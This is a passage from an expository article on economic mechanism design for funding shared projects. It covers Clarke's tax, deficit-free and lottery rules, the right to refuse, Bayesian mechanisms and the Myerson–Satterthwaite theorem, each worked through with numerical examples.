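The computer-designed rules come within 0.0001 of the limit for groups of four and five people, which confirms the 2012 conjecture for those sizes. Nobody knows whether any rule reaches the limit for groups of six or more.

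### Why a better guarantee can cost more

These guarantees may seem to contradict the theorem that no rule without deficits always does at least as well as Clarke's tax. But a rule can improve the worst case and do worse in others. Guo's 2023 rule for three people is short enough to check by hand. With the cost scaled to 1 and x ≤ y standing for the other two people's values, a person pays h minus the others' total value if the group builds, and h − 2/3 if it doesn't, where

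h = 2/3 + (2/3)·max(x + y − 1, 0) + (1/6)·max(5x + 3y − 2, 0).

| Values | Achievable welfare | Surplus under Clarke's tax | Surplus under Guo's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180, 90, 60 | 330 | 50 | 45 |
| 300, 0, 0 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| 300, 300, 300 | 900 | 0 | 300 |

In the first case, Ann still pays 50 and Carol receives 5. In the second, the supporter still pays 200, but the other two receive 50 each. In the third, everyone wants the project and nobody is pivotal, yet each person pays 100 on top of their share. Each of them would rather not have taken part and let the other two build the project.

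The rule is therefore neither pay-only nor consistent with universal participation. Research on worst-case guarantees requires neither property, only that the group never runs a deficit.

The better guarantee can come with a larger average surplus. If all values between 0 and 300 are equally likely, Guo's three-person rule leaves an average surplus of 41.67, more than twice the 19.44 under Clarke's tax. Other rules with the same guarantee may leave less on average.

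Wang and colleagues also trained networks to minimize average waste, and describe the results as near-optimal. With the same distribution and three people, their rule wastes 7.9% of achievable welfare on average. Clarke's tax wastes less, at most 6.5%, because its waste of 19.44 is 6.5% of the cost and achievable welfare is never below the cost.

### Estimating the missing report in large groups

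Naroditskiy and co-authors' upper limits approach 100% as the group grows, which raised the question of whether any rule's guarantee does the same. The 2019 paper showed that one does, assuming that every value is a fraction of the cost with a limited denominator. This assumption is restrictive even though money comes in whole cents, because when a very large group's total value is close to the cost, almost everyone must value the project at exactly zero. If everyone instead valued it at exactly their share of the cost, that paper's rule would collect almost three times the achievable welfare.

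In October 2026, Guo proved the result without this assumption. His rule starts from the shortfall, which is the amount by which the total value falls below the cost, or zero if it doesn't. The budget would balance if each person's hᵢ were the others' total net value plus (n − 1)/n times the shortfall. But the shortfall depends on person i's own report, so the rule has to estimate it from the others' reports:

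1. Fill in person i's missing report with one of the others' reports, work out the shortfall, and average over all the possible choices.
2. Estimate how far off this method is by testing it on the others' reports. For each filled-in total, swap one of those reports for another at random and see how much the average shortfall changes.
3. Add the estimated error to the estimate.
4. Estimate the error that remains, and repeat.

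In the running example, the true shortfall is zero. Ann sees values of 90 and 60. Filling in 90 gives a total of 240, which is 60 short, and filling in 60 gives 210, which is 90 short. Her first estimate is the average of the two shortfalls, 75.

Bob sees 180 and 60, so his filled-in totals are 420 and 300. Neither is short of the cost of 300, so his first estimate is zero. No swap brings the 420 total below the cost. A quarter of the swaps from the 300 total replace 180 with 60 and leave it 120 short, so the method would give an average shortfall of 30 when the truth is zero. The estimated error is 0 for the 420 total and −30 for the 300 total, which averages −15.

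| | Ann | Bob | Carol | Average | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 75 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Estimated error | 0 | −15 | −3.75 | −6.25 | |
| Second estimate | 75 | −15 | −3.75 | 18.75 | 37.50 |

The surplus is n − 1 times the gap between the average estimate and the true shortfall, so one correction reduces it from 50 to 37.50. The estimates can also be too low, so the rule adds the charge described earlier to prevent a deficit.

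Guo first bounds the error for a simpler version in which the random draws include person i's own report. After m rounds, the average estimate is off by at most the mean report divided by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. To prove this, he writes the error as a combination of waves. Each round multiplies each wave by a fixed factor between 0 and 1. Some waves barely shrink, but a theorem from complex analysis limits how much they can contribute to the error.

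Removing the person's own report from the draws adds an error of at most 4m·2ᵐ/n times the mean report. More rounds reduce the first error but increase this one, so Guo lets the number of rounds grow with the logarithm of n. The guaranteed share of welfare is then 1 − O(1/log log n).

The guarantee improves extremely slowly as the group grows. By Guo's formulas, it is above zero only for groups of more than about 10,000 people, and it exceeds the 2019 rule's guarantee of one half only above 100 trillion. The rule may do much better than its proven guarantee, but for now the result answers a theoretical question without giving real groups a better rule. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the repeated correction and a first proof, and Guo then rewrote the proof over more than twenty passes.

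### Giving the surplus to someone outside the decision

A simpler way to return all the money is to leave one person out of the decision and give that person the others' Clarke taxes, as when Ann and Carol decided without Bob. But the group may then make the wrong decision.

| Person left out | Others' total | Decision | Tax paid by Ann | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | −50 | Do not build | – | – |
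| Bob | +40 | Build | 40 | Bob |
| Carol | +70 | Build | 10 | Carol |

If the group draws the excluded person by lot, it builds the project two times out of three and gains 20 on average. Under Clarke's tax, the group ends up 20 worse off than without the project.

If the decision is wrong, the group loses at most the excluded person's own stake, because the decision is right for the others as a group. This makes the loss small in large groups. If net values average zero, the excluded person's value adds nothing on average, so the expected gain is the same as for a group with one fewer member. With ten people whose net values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the expected gain falls from 0.732 to 0.695, a loss of 5%, while Clarke's tax wastes 49%. With 100 people, the figures are 0.5% and 50%.

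The lottery also does well in a small group that tends to favour building. For three people with values spread evenly between 0 and 300, it loses 8.80 on average, less than half of what Clarke's tax wastes.

Hashimoto and Shiozawa reached a similar conclusion by simulation. In groups of three to ten, the lottery produced higher average welfare than Clarke's tax, majority voting and two other rules without payments. They also proved that no strategy-proof rule, with or without a lottery, leaves everyone at least as well off as the lottery does in every case and someone better off in some. But the same is true of majority voting, so this proof alone doesn't favour the lottery.

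Nath and Sandholm show that choosing to exclude someone whose report wouldn't have affected the decision spoils the incentives, even though the exclusion itself would never make the decision wrong. The excluded person receives the surplus, so people have a reason to misreport to raise their chance of being excluded. The group can avoid this by first drawing a default recipient by lot and then looking for an irrelevant person among the rest, using only their reports. But this leads to exactly the same decisions as the plain lottery.

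Nath and Sandholm found that with two options, a lottery roughly halves the largest possible loss compared with always excluding the same person. With more options than people, it doesn't reduce that loss at all. They also tested the lottery on film and joke ratings. The average loss was about a fifth of the theoretical worst case in groups of 10, and about a hundredth in groups of 210. These tests treat ratings as if they were amounts of money, so they are weak evidence of what people would pay.

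### Reporting in turn

The last possibility keeps Clarke's tax but lets people report one after another, each knowing the earlier reports. Apt and Estévez-Fernández (2008), in *Sequential pivotal mechanisms for public project problems*, suggest how people who care about the others could then report:

- Anyone whose value brings the running total up to the cost reports the full cost.
- If the total is still below the cost, the last person reports zero.
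- Everyone else reports honestly.

Suppose Ann reports 180, Carol reports 60 and Bob reports last. His value of 90 brings the total to 330, so he reports 300. The group still builds, and Bob still pays no tax. But Ann is no longer pivotal, because Bob's and Carol's reports are now enough without her. She no longer pays her tax of 50, and nobody is worse off.

There is always an order that removes all the taxes in this way. The last person in the order only has to be someone who would not be pivotal if everyone were honest, and such a person always exists. If the group builds and everyone were pivotal, leaving out any one person would make the total net value negative. Adding up these n totals gives n − 1 times the full total, so the full total would also be negative, but the group builds only if the full total is not negative. A similar argument applies if the group doesn't build.

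The designer can't choose this order without already knowing people's values. A random order works two times out of three, because Ann still pays 50 if she comes last.

The method also depends on goodwill, because Bob gains nothing by sparing Ann the tax and could just as easily raise it to 80 by reporting a net value of −40. It isn't strategy-proof either, because an early reporter can exploit the others' generosity. Suppose the values are 180, 60 and 30, so the project isn't worth its cost. If Ann goes first and reports 300, the other two see a total above the cost and also report 300. The group builds the project, nobody pays a tax, and Ann gains 80 while the group loses 30. If the others had reported honestly, Ann would have paid a tax of 110 and lost 30 by lying.

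Apt and Estévez-Fernández prove that their strategies form a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by being the only one to change strategy. But their definition allows only strategies that would be best if later reports did not depend on earlier ones, which excludes lies like Ann's.

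## Giving people the right to refuse

With compulsory shares plus Clarke's tax, Bob is 10 worse off and Carol 40 worse off than they would be without the project. They accept the project only because the group can make them pay. If they could refuse, the group would have to find payments that all three would accept.

### What it costs to let people refuse

Without compulsory shares, people's payments must fund the whole project. An efficient, strategy-proof rule can then charge each person the project's cost minus the total value the others report placing on it.

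| | Ann | Bob | Carol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 180 | 90 | 60 | 330 |
| Whole payment under Clarke's tax | 150 | 100 | 100 | 350 |
| Final position | 30 | −10 | −40 | −20 |
| Whole payment with a right to refuse | 150 | 60 | 30 | 240 |
| Final position | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |

All three now gain, but the payments fall 60 short of the cost. Leaving someone out now also removes the share that person would pay, so a person is pivotal if the others' values don't cover the whole cost. This makes Bob and Carol pivotal, although they weren't under Clarke's tax.

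When everyone is pivotal, each person ends up with the project's whole gain, as in Green and Laffont's subsidy scheme. The deficit is therefore n − 1 times the gain, which here is 2 × 30 = 60.

Anyone who isn't pivotal pays nothing. If all three people valued the project at 300, any two of their values would cover the cost, so nobody would pay, leaving the whole cost of 300 unfunded. If each person's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 300, the group builds five times out of six. Averaged over all cases, including those where nothing is built, the cost is 250 and the payments raise 75. The average deficit of 175 is larger than the project's average gain of 162.50.

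If people may refuse, no other efficient, strategy-proof rule can collect more from Ann, Bob and Carol. Ann's payment must be the same for every report of hers that leads the group to build, so if it were above 150, she would refuse whenever her value was exactly 150. By the same argument, Bob can pay at most 60 and Carol at most 30.

This example proves the first of two impossibilities due to Green and Laffont, and the second follows from it:

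- No efficient, strategy-proof and individually rational rule always avoids a deficit.
- No efficient, strategy-proof and individually rational rule always balances the budget exactly.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite later proved a similar result for trade between one buyer and one seller, which holds even if honesty only has to be the best strategy on average.

Green and colleagues assume that taxes outside the mechanism cover such deficits. But if Ann, Bob and Carol have to pay those taxes, they still can't refuse to contribute.

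The designer has a little more freedom if people decide whether to join knowing their own value but not the others'. They will then accept a rule that sometimes leaves them worse off, as long as they expect to gain on average. *The fiscal limits of efficient trade* shows that this doesn't reduce the average deficit, but it can make the largest deficit much smaller. For a buyer and a seller whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the largest deficit falls from 1 to 1/4.

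The same method works for two people sharing a project that costs 300, if their values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 300. Under the basic rule, the deficit equals the gain, so it can reach 300. The method adds an extra charge for each person, equal to any excess of the other's value over 150, minus 37.50. This extra charge averages zero, so joining is as attractive as before, and nobody can influence their own extra charge. The average deficit is still 50, but it can never exceed 75. However, the organiser sometimes pays people when the project doesn't go ahead. If both values are zero, for example, each person receives 37.50.

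### Projects that harm someone

If a project harms someone even before they pay anything, a group can't undertake it under a rule that is both pay-only and individually rational:

1. Suppose the project is worth vᵢ < 0 to person i. If the group builds, individual rationality requires vᵢ − pᵢ ≥ 0, so pᵢ must be negative.
2. A pay-only rule requires pᵢ ≥ 0, so the group can't build.

Some projects are worth building even though they harm some people, so an efficient rule that lets people refuse must sometimes pay compensation. Kuzmics and Steg give the example of a landowner who wants to develop a forest plot, which would hurt the neighbours. Suppose there is just one neighbour, who would lose 30, and the landowner would gain 100. Development is efficient, but the neighbour will refuse unless she receives at least 30.

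A strategy-proof rule has to pay her far more than that. The development goes ahead if she reports any loss up to 100, so if her loss might really be that large, she must receive 100 for any report in that range. By the same reasoning, the landowner pays only 30. The deficit is 70, which is again n − 1 times the gain.

In tax-on-top accounts, the conflict arises for anyone who values the project at less than their share of its cost. Bob would need a subsidy of at least 10, and Carol one of at least 40. If the group bans subsidies and keeps the right to refuse, it can build the project only if everyone consents.

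### How much outside information would help

The two impossibilities assume that the designer knows nothing about people's values except what they report. In October 2026, Yuta Nakamura measured how severe each one is by asking how much outside information would remove it. In *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, someone outside the group supplies a number r, and the rule works as follows:

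1. The number r must be such that the project's total gain, if there is any, lies between (n − 1)/n times r and r. With three people, that means between two thirds of r and r.
2. Let T be the lower of these two limits. The group builds if the reported net values total at least T.
3. If the group builds, each person pays a tax of T minus the others' total net value, or receives money if this is negative. If the group doesn't build, nobody pays anything.

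Suppose an engineer says that any gain from Ann, Bob and Carol's project must lie between 24 and 36. The net values total 30, so the group builds. Ann pays a tax of 24 + 50 = 74, Bob receives 16 and Carol receives 46. Each ends up 6 better off than without the project, and 12 is left over.

Honest reporting is still everyone's best choice, for the same reason as in a Groves mechanism. Each person gets the total net value minus T if the group builds and zero if it doesn't, so they want the group to build exactly when the total reaches T.

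The next table shows what happens with other values of r when the true gain is 30.

| r | T | Decision | Each person's final position | Surplus (minus = deficit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 16 | Build | 14 | −12 |
| 30 | 20 | Build | 10 | 0 |
| 36 | 24 | Build | 6 | 12 |
| 45 | 30 | Build | 0 | 30 |
| 60 | 40 | Do not build | 0 | 0 |

Any r from 30 to 45 avoids the first impossibility. If r is too low, the rule runs a deficit, and if r is too high, the group gives up a worthwhile project. In either case, nobody has a reason to lie and nobody ends up worse off than without the project. The honest reports also show afterwards whether r was right.

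Nakamura proves that the limits on the gain can't be wider. Suppose the gain could lie anywhere between L and H. Under an efficient, strategy-proof rule, each person's final position rises by 1 whenever the gain rises by 1. Nobody may end up below zero when the gain is L, so each person gets at least H − L when it is H. Together, n people then get at least n(H − L), which can't exceed H without outside money. L must therefore be at least (n − 1)/n times H.

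The budget balances exactly only if the final positions add up to the gain. But their sum rises by n whenever the gain rises by 1, so the two can be equal at only one size of gain. The outsider therefore has to know exactly how large any gain would be, as in the row where r is 30. This makes the second impossibility more severe than the first. Nakamura's proof that less precise knowledge is not enough covers decisions with at least three options, including doing nothing.

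The first impossibility requires information that is most realistic to have when few people are involved. Nakamura's example is a boundary dispute between two landowners, where a mediator might use land records and crop yields to estimate the gain from a settlement. With two people, the upper limit can be twice the lower one.

Suppose the mediator concludes that settling would gain Lena and Milo between 50 and 100 in total, if it gains them anything. They have two possible boundaries:

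| | Lena | Milo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a boundary along the stream | 110 | −30 | 80 |
| Value of a boundary along the wall | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Money received (minus = paid) with the stream | −80 | 60 | −20 |
| Final position with the stream | 30 | 30 | 60 |

The stream has the higher total, and 80 is above the lower limit of 50. Lena pays 80, Milo receives 60, and the remaining 20 goes to neither of them. If Milo claimed that the stream would cost him 45, it would still win and he would still receive 60, but Lena would pay 95 instead of 80. If he claimed 70, the wall would win and he would pay 10, leaving him with 10 instead of 30.

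The mediator mustn't rely on the landowners' own estimates of the gain. A lower r leaves both of them better off if they settle, so they would have a reason to understate the gain. In larger groups, the estimate must be much more precise. With ten people, the lower limit has to be at least 90% of the upper one, and with a hundred people, at least 99%. Even someone who knew the gain that precisely would still need the reports to learn who gains, who loses and whether there is any gain at all.

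### What a refuser gives up

Individual rationality compares each person's final position with having no project, as if everyone had a veto. In practice, someone who refuses to pay for a public good may still enjoy it if the others pay. According to Healy's thesis chapter *Equilibrium Participation in Public Goods Allocations*, Green and Laffont therefore defended individual rationality on ethical grounds, as a natural right to keep what one already has.

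Under universal participation, the others instead decide without the refuser, who still has to pay a share if they build. A third possibility is that the refuser neither votes nor pays, and the others build only if their own values cover the full cost. The table shows what a person would get from each kind of refusal, which is the least they would accept for taking part.

| What the refuser gives up | Ann | Bob | Carol | Each person, if all values were 300 |
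|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project (individual rationality) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The vote (universal participation) | 0 | −10 | −40 | 200 |
| The vote and the payment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 |

Clarke's tax gives Ann 30, Bob −10 and Carol −40, and it would give each of them 200 in the last column. It therefore meets universal participation, though Bob and Carol are only just willing to participate. The payments of 150, 60 and 30 leave everyone with 30, and the same rule would leave each person with 300 in the last column. It satisfies every row, but it collects nothing in the last column.

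Healy studies the third kind of refusal when the group also chooses how much of the good to buy. If someone withholds their payment, the others' money still buys a smaller amount. Suppose Jo and Kit can buy a public good at 10 per unit, and y units are worth 21y − 2y² to Jo and 77y − 9y² to Kit. The efficient amount is 4 units, which cost 40. If each pays 20, Jo's net gain is 32. If Jo doesn't pay, Kit's 20 still buys 2 units, which are worth 34 to Jo, so Jo refuses.

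Charging Jo 30 and Kit 10 solves the problem, even though Jo's bill goes up. Jo ends up with 22, while refusing would leave only 1 unit, worth 19 to Jo. Kit also does better by paying. But a group can't make every member responsible for most of the spending. Healy proves that as a group grows by adding copies of its members, the set of outcomes in which everybody is willing to pay shrinks towards the outcome in which nobody contributes.

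A group could threaten to build nothing if anyone refuses to take part, but the remaining members might then prefer to build anyway. The group could instead promise to hand everyone's payments to an outsider if anyone refuses, but that outsider would profit from a single refusal and could bribe someone to refuse. Healy concludes that public goods mechanisms need some form of coercion to reach good outcomes.

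### Paying when nothing goes ahead

Even people who accept compulsory shares might object that Clarke's tax can charge them when the project isn't built. If Carol valued the project at 25 instead of 60, the total value would be 295 and the group wouldn't build. Bob would still pay a tax of 5 and Carol one of 70, because each of them would have changed the decision. *A Primer on Strategic Games* gives a similar case, with a cost of 30 and values of 4, 3 and 22, in which the project doesn't go ahead but two people pay taxes of 5 and 6.

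In *A Solution to the Public Good Provision Problem*, Fryxell objects that nobody should pay if nothing is produced. His alternative, the cost-sharing pivotal mechanism, is for large populations whose government can tax. It is efficient and strategy-proof, and its budget comes closer to balance as the population grows. It also satisfies a new participation constraint and a new fairness principle, both of which Clarke's rule violates.

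Fryxell's objection is hard to answer in a small group. Ann, Bob and Carol could each stop the project by reporting a value of zero. If they owed nothing when it didn't go ahead, an efficient, strategy-proof rule could charge them no more than 150, 60 and 30 when it went ahead. This leaves the same deficit of 60, even though nobody has a right to refuse.

A larger group can avoid this because one person may no longer be able to stop the project. Suppose ten people each value a project costing 300 at 60. Any nine of them value it at 540 in total, so the group builds even if one person reports zero. It can therefore charge each person an equal share of 30 without affecting anyone's report, and the budget balances. But if one of the ten valued the project at only 10, they would still have to pay 30 and lose 20, so the group needs the power to tax.

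Payments can still fall far short of the cost when the decision is close. Suppose a project costs 298 and 100 people each value it at 3. The total value is 300, so everyone is pivotal. Each person then pays at most 1, which leaves a deficit of at least 198. Such close decisions are rare in large populations, but their deficits can be a substantial part of the cost.

### When compulsion is justified

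Bierbrauer (2009), in *On the Legitimacy of Coercion for the Financing of Public Goods*, asks which rule people would choose before they know what they will want. For example, some people will cross a new bridge often and others hardly ever. The rare users can be made to pay for a bridge they don't value if everyone only has to expect a gain before learning how often they will cross, but not if everyone has to gain after learning this.

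Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol choose a rule when each knows only that their value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 300. With compulsory shares of 100 and Clarke's tax, each expects to gain 47.69. If they split the cost equally but each could veto the project, each would expect to gain only 29.63. They would therefore choose the compulsory rule, knowing that it might make them pay for something they don't want.

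That choice assumes whoever runs the scheme serves its members. An authority that served only itself could use the same power to raise charges until the members' expected gain was zero. Bierbrauer shows that such an authority would still provide the efficient amount of the public good but keep the entire gain. People would then be better off with a right to refuse, even though it leads to too little provision. The authority doesn't know how much each person would pay, so it has to leave people some of the gain to get them to agree.

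Bierbrauer reaches the same conclusion about a regulator who sells a private firm the right to provide the good and collect payments. The firm may be able to take the whole gain, so it shouldn't have the power to charge anyone more than the good is worth to them.

The case for compulsion is also weaker where voluntary payment can work. *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions* (Norman, 2002) studies goods from which a group can exclude people who don't pay. In a large population, a fixed entry fee does almost as well as the best voluntary scheme and gives nobody a reason to lie. But the fee keeps out people who would have enjoyed the good at no extra cost.

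Even without exclusion, *Strength in Numbers* (2021) finds strategy-proof and individually rational rules that come close to efficiency in large groups and cover the project's cost on average. This result holds if the cost grows more slowly than the square root of the number of people, so that it less than doubles when the number of people quadruples. A radio broadcast might meet this condition, but a subway network that grows with its city would not.

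The protection people get from a right to refuse also depends on what happens after a refusal. Grüner assumes in *Public Goods, Participation Constraints and Democracy* that a refusal leads to a majority vote, with the cost shared equally, instead of cancelling the project. People who value the project little may then prefer an efficient scheme with a balanced budget, because they could pay even more if the majority outvoted them. In some but not all cases, such a scheme can leave everyone at least as well off on average as majority voting would.

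*Public Goods and the Justification for the State*, an essay on the philosopher David Schmidtz, raises the objection that coercion makes honest holdouts pay for things they don't want. Carol is an honest holdout because she isn't trying to enjoy the project at the others' expense and would rather go without it than pay 100. Bierbrauer's argument doesn't fully answer the objection in her case, since she already knows she will lose. It is more persuasive when a group makes many decisions and the people who lose from one can expect to gain from others.

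## Asking for honesty only on average

Under Clarke's tax, honesty is best for Ann even if she knows exactly what Bob and Carol will report. She will rarely know that, so a designer could require only that honesty be best for her on average over the values the others might have, assuming that they are honest too. Economists call this "Bayesian incentive compatibility". This weaker requirement lets the group take the efficient decision and balance its budget exactly every time, but the designer and the members must all agree on how likely the different values are.

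### Paying people for their expected effect

Hoffmann and Renes (2016), in *Flip a coin or vote*, trace the rule that does this to 1979 papers by Kenneth Arrow and by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet. Its name is the expected-externality mechanism, an externality being the effect of one person's choice on others. It works as follows:

1. Add up the reported net values, and build if the total is zero or more.
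2. Look at person i's report alone, and work out how much the decision will be worth to the others on average.
3. Pay person i that amount, and split the bill equally among the others.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for everyone else.

The payment makes person i care about the others' expected benefit as much as their own, so person i wants the decision with the highest expected total benefit, and honest reporting leads to that decision. Person i also helps to pay the others, but the amounts person i contributes depend only on the others' reports.

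The other members fund each member's payment, so the budget balances. A Groves mechanism can't do this because its payments use the others' actual total under the decision, which depends on everyone's reports. The expected total depends only on the recipient's report, so the other members can fund it without affecting their own incentives.

Suppose two people's net values are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. If one of them reports x, the group builds when the other's value, y, is at least −x. On average, the decision is then worth

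∫ y/2 dy from −x to 1 = (1 − x²)/4

to the other person. The first person receives this amount and pays (1 − y²)/4 towards the other's payment, so on balance they receive

(y² − x²)/4.

Whatever one person pays, the other receives. If their net values are 0.8 and −0.6, for example, the project goes ahead and the supporter pays the opponent 0.07.

To check that honesty is best, take a person whose true net value is w. The chance of building is (1 + x)/2 and the bill for the other's payment averages 1/6, so reporting x gives them an expected utility of

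w(1 + x)/2 + (1 − x²)/4 − 1/6.

This changes with x at the rate (w − x)/2, so it is highest when x equals w. The pair keep the entire expected gain of 1/3, whereas Clarke's tax would have taken half of it. But the rule isn't pay-only, because the person whose net value is closer to zero receives money.

The next table applies the mechanism to Ann, Bob and Carol, assuming that all values between 0 and 300 are equally likely.

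| | Ann | Bob | Carol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net value | 80 | −10 | −40 | 30 |
| Payment for expected effect on the others | 109.60 | 114.70 | 112.80 | 337.10 |
| Half of the other two people's payments | 113.75 | 111.20 | 112.15 | 337.10 |
| Tax (minus = subsidy) | 4.15 | −3.50 | −0.65 | 0 |
| Final position | 75.85 | −6.50 | −39.35 | 30 |

Ann pays 4.15 instead of the 50 she owes under Clarke's tax, and all three end up better off than under that tax.

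### When the probabilities are wrong

The payments keep people honest only if the designer has the right probabilities. In the two-person example, suppose someone who would lose 0.4 from the project learns that the other person favours it. The other person's value must then lie between 0 and 1, which makes each value in that range twice as likely as the designer assumed. The person who would lose 0.4 now does best by reporting a loss of 0.8. If the project is worth 0.6 to the other person, this lie stops it, and the two miss out on a net gain of 0.2.

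Hellwig extends the mechanism to groups whose values all depend on an unobserved common shock, by averaging the payments over the possible shocks. The extended mechanism still makes the efficient decision and balances the budget exactly. But Hellwig also proves that, for more than two people, no rule that treats everyone alike can do both and keep honesty best even if the probabilities of the shocks, or their effects on people's values, turn out to be different than the designer assumed.

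### Who would refuse to take part

In the two-person example, an honest person with net value w has an expected utility of

(1 + w)²/4 − 1/6.

At w = −1, this is −1/6. A person with this value almost always stops the project, so they neither gain nor lose from the decision. They receive no payment for their effect on the other person, but still owe an average of 1/6 towards the other's payment. They would do better to refuse to take part, as would anyone with a net value below about −0.18, a range that covers 41% of the possible values.

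Before learning their own values, both people would agree to the rule, because each expects to gain 1/6. Even someone whose value is −1 would rather take part than let the other decide alone, since they would lose 1/2 on average by abstaining. The mechanism therefore satisfies universal participation on average, but not individual rationality.

Hoffmann and Renes tested this difference in a laboratory with 150 people, mostly students. Participants in groups of three chose between pairs of decision rules, and the computer randomly selected one member's choice to apply. In the version where each person's value for the project was equally likely to be −3, −1, 1 or 3, people who didn't yet know their value chose the expected-externality mechanism over having no project 77% of the time. Once they knew their values, people who would lose from the project tended to choose the rule that guaranteed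 no project whenever it was available.

### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

A designer might hope to satisfy these people with different payments. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, prove that this is impossible in the simplest case, where one seller owns an object that one buyer might want. Each knows only their own value for it. The two values are independent, each can lie anywhere in a known range, and the two ranges overlap. The theorem states that no way of bargaining can meet all of these requirements:

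- The buyer gets the object exactly when it is worth more to them than to the seller.
- Each person's strategy is best on average, given the other's.
- Each person expects not to lose once they know their own value.
- Nobody outside the trade contributes money.

The theorem covers haggling as well as formal reports, because a designer could replace any bargaining game with a rule that asks both people for their values and then carries out what they would have done in the game. If their strategies were best in the game, honesty is best under the new rule.

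The proof calculates how much people must gain to stay honest, and compares this with what the trade produces:

1. If honesty is best on average, the buyer's expected gain must rise with their value at a rate equal to their chance of getting the object. Otherwise a slightly false report would pay.
2. The buyer's expected gain is therefore the gain at the lowest possible value plus a total that depends only on when trade takes place. The same is true of the seller, starting from the highest possible value and working down.
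3. Neither starting amount can be negative, or that person would refuse. This sets a minimum for what the two must gain together.
4. With efficient trade, the minimum exceeds the gain that the trade produces, so someone else must make up the difference.

Let F₁(t) and F₂(t) be the probabilities that the seller's and the buyer's values are below t. The smallest expected deficit is then

∫ F₁(t)·(1 − F₂(t)) dt,

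taken from the buyer's lowest possible value to the seller's highest. It is above zero whenever the ranges overlap.

Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With efficient trade, a buyer with value v gets the object with probability v, so their expected gain must be at least v²/2, which averages 1/6. The seller's gain must also average at least 1/6. Together they must gain at least 1/3 on average, but efficient trade produces only 1/6, so the average deficit is at least 1/6.

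### The best that voluntary trade can do

Without outside money, some worthwhile trades have to fail. In the uniform example, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the two values must differ by at least 1/2 on average when trade happens. Under efficient trade the average difference is only 1/3. Giving up the trades with the smallest gains raises this average with the least loss. If the two people trade only when the difference is at least k, the average difference is (1 + 2k)/3, which reaches 1/2 when k is 1/4.

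The best feasible rule therefore makes a trade only if the buyer values the object at least 1/4 more than the seller does. The expected gain is

∫ t(1 − t) dt from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64,

or 84% of the 1/6 available. The number of trades falls further, from half of all meetings to 28%.

A simple game achieves this. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied bargaining in which the buyer and seller each name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In one equilibrium of the uniform example, a seller with value c asks for ⅔c + ¼ and a buyer with value v offers ⅔v + 1/12. If the object is worth 0.3 to the seller and 0.5 to the buyer, the seller asks for 0.45 and the buyer offers 0.42, so they don't trade, although trading would have gained them 0.2 in total.

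A broker who controlled the trade and wanted to maximise profit would allow even less of it. In the same example, trade would happen only if the buyer's value exceeded the seller's by at least 1/2. The expected gain from trade would fall to 1/12, and the broker would keep half of that gain.

The theorem depends on its assumptions about people's values. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, all with equal chances. A fixed price of 2, with trade only if both agree, gives the efficient result without lies or subsidies. If values are correlated, each person can infer something about the other's value from their own. A designer who knows exactly how the values are related can add bets on the other's report that make lying unattractive, but these bets are very sensitive to mistakes about the probabilities. Garratt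 and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that utility is linear in money and find that efficient trade is possible if people's utility functions don't respond too strongly to their private information.

### Trade as a public decision

A sale is a yes-or-no decision that affects two people. If it goes ahead, the buyer gains the value of the object and the seller loses it. The decision costs nothing. Kuzmics and Steg put wage negotiations and villagers jointly buying a castle in the same class.

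Some public project decisions are equivalent to a trade between a buyer and a seller. Suppose two people consider a project costing 300, and each values it at anything from 0 to 300. If the second person values it at 120, the project is worth building only if the first values it at 180 or more. The second person is therefore like a seller whose object is worth 180 to them. Every result for the uniform trade applies here, with amounts multiplied by 300. Without outside money, the best rule builds only if the two values total at least 375, and its average gain is 42.19, compared with 50 from efficient building.

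Green and Laffont had already shown that an efficient rule can't always avoid a deficit if people may refuse to take part and honesty must be their best choice whatever others report. The new theorem shows that this is still true when honesty and participation only have to be best on average. The rule then runs a deficit on average, so surpluses from other projects of the same kind can't cover it.

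| | Nobody may refuse | Anyone may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty best in every case | Efficient without a deficit, but sometimes with a surplus | Efficient only with outside money |
| Honesty best on average | Efficient with an exactly balanced budget | Efficient only with outside money |

Asking for honesty only on average doesn't reduce the average deficit either. Under the strategy-proof rule for trade, the buyer pays the seller's value and the seller receives the buyer's value, so outsiders must cover a deficit that also averages 1/6 in the uniform example. Kuzmics and Steg point out that, with independent values, no efficient rule with a right to refuse has a lower expected deficit than this kind of rule. A designer who must let people refuse therefore gains little by giving up strategy-proofness. However, Myerson and Satterthwaite's result requires independent values with a known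 distribution, while Green and Laffont's requires no assumptions about probabilities.

### Large groups with a right to refuse

Two traders can still capture 84% of the possible gain, but in a large group a right to refuse can destroy almost all of it. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, consider a yes-or-no decision to which everyone must agree. They prove that, if values are independent and private, the chance of an efficient "yes" generally goes to zero as the group grows. One of their examples shows that this can happen even when everyone knows from the start that "yes" is efficient. The result contrasts with the Coase theorem, under which people who are free to bargain will reach the efficient outcome.

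Someone who values the project at zero can't be made to pay anything on average, and any other member can pretend to be that person. So a member who values the project at 300 will pay, on average, at most 300 times the increase in the chance of building that comes from reporting 300 instead of zero. In a large group, one report hardly changes that chance, so this limit is small.

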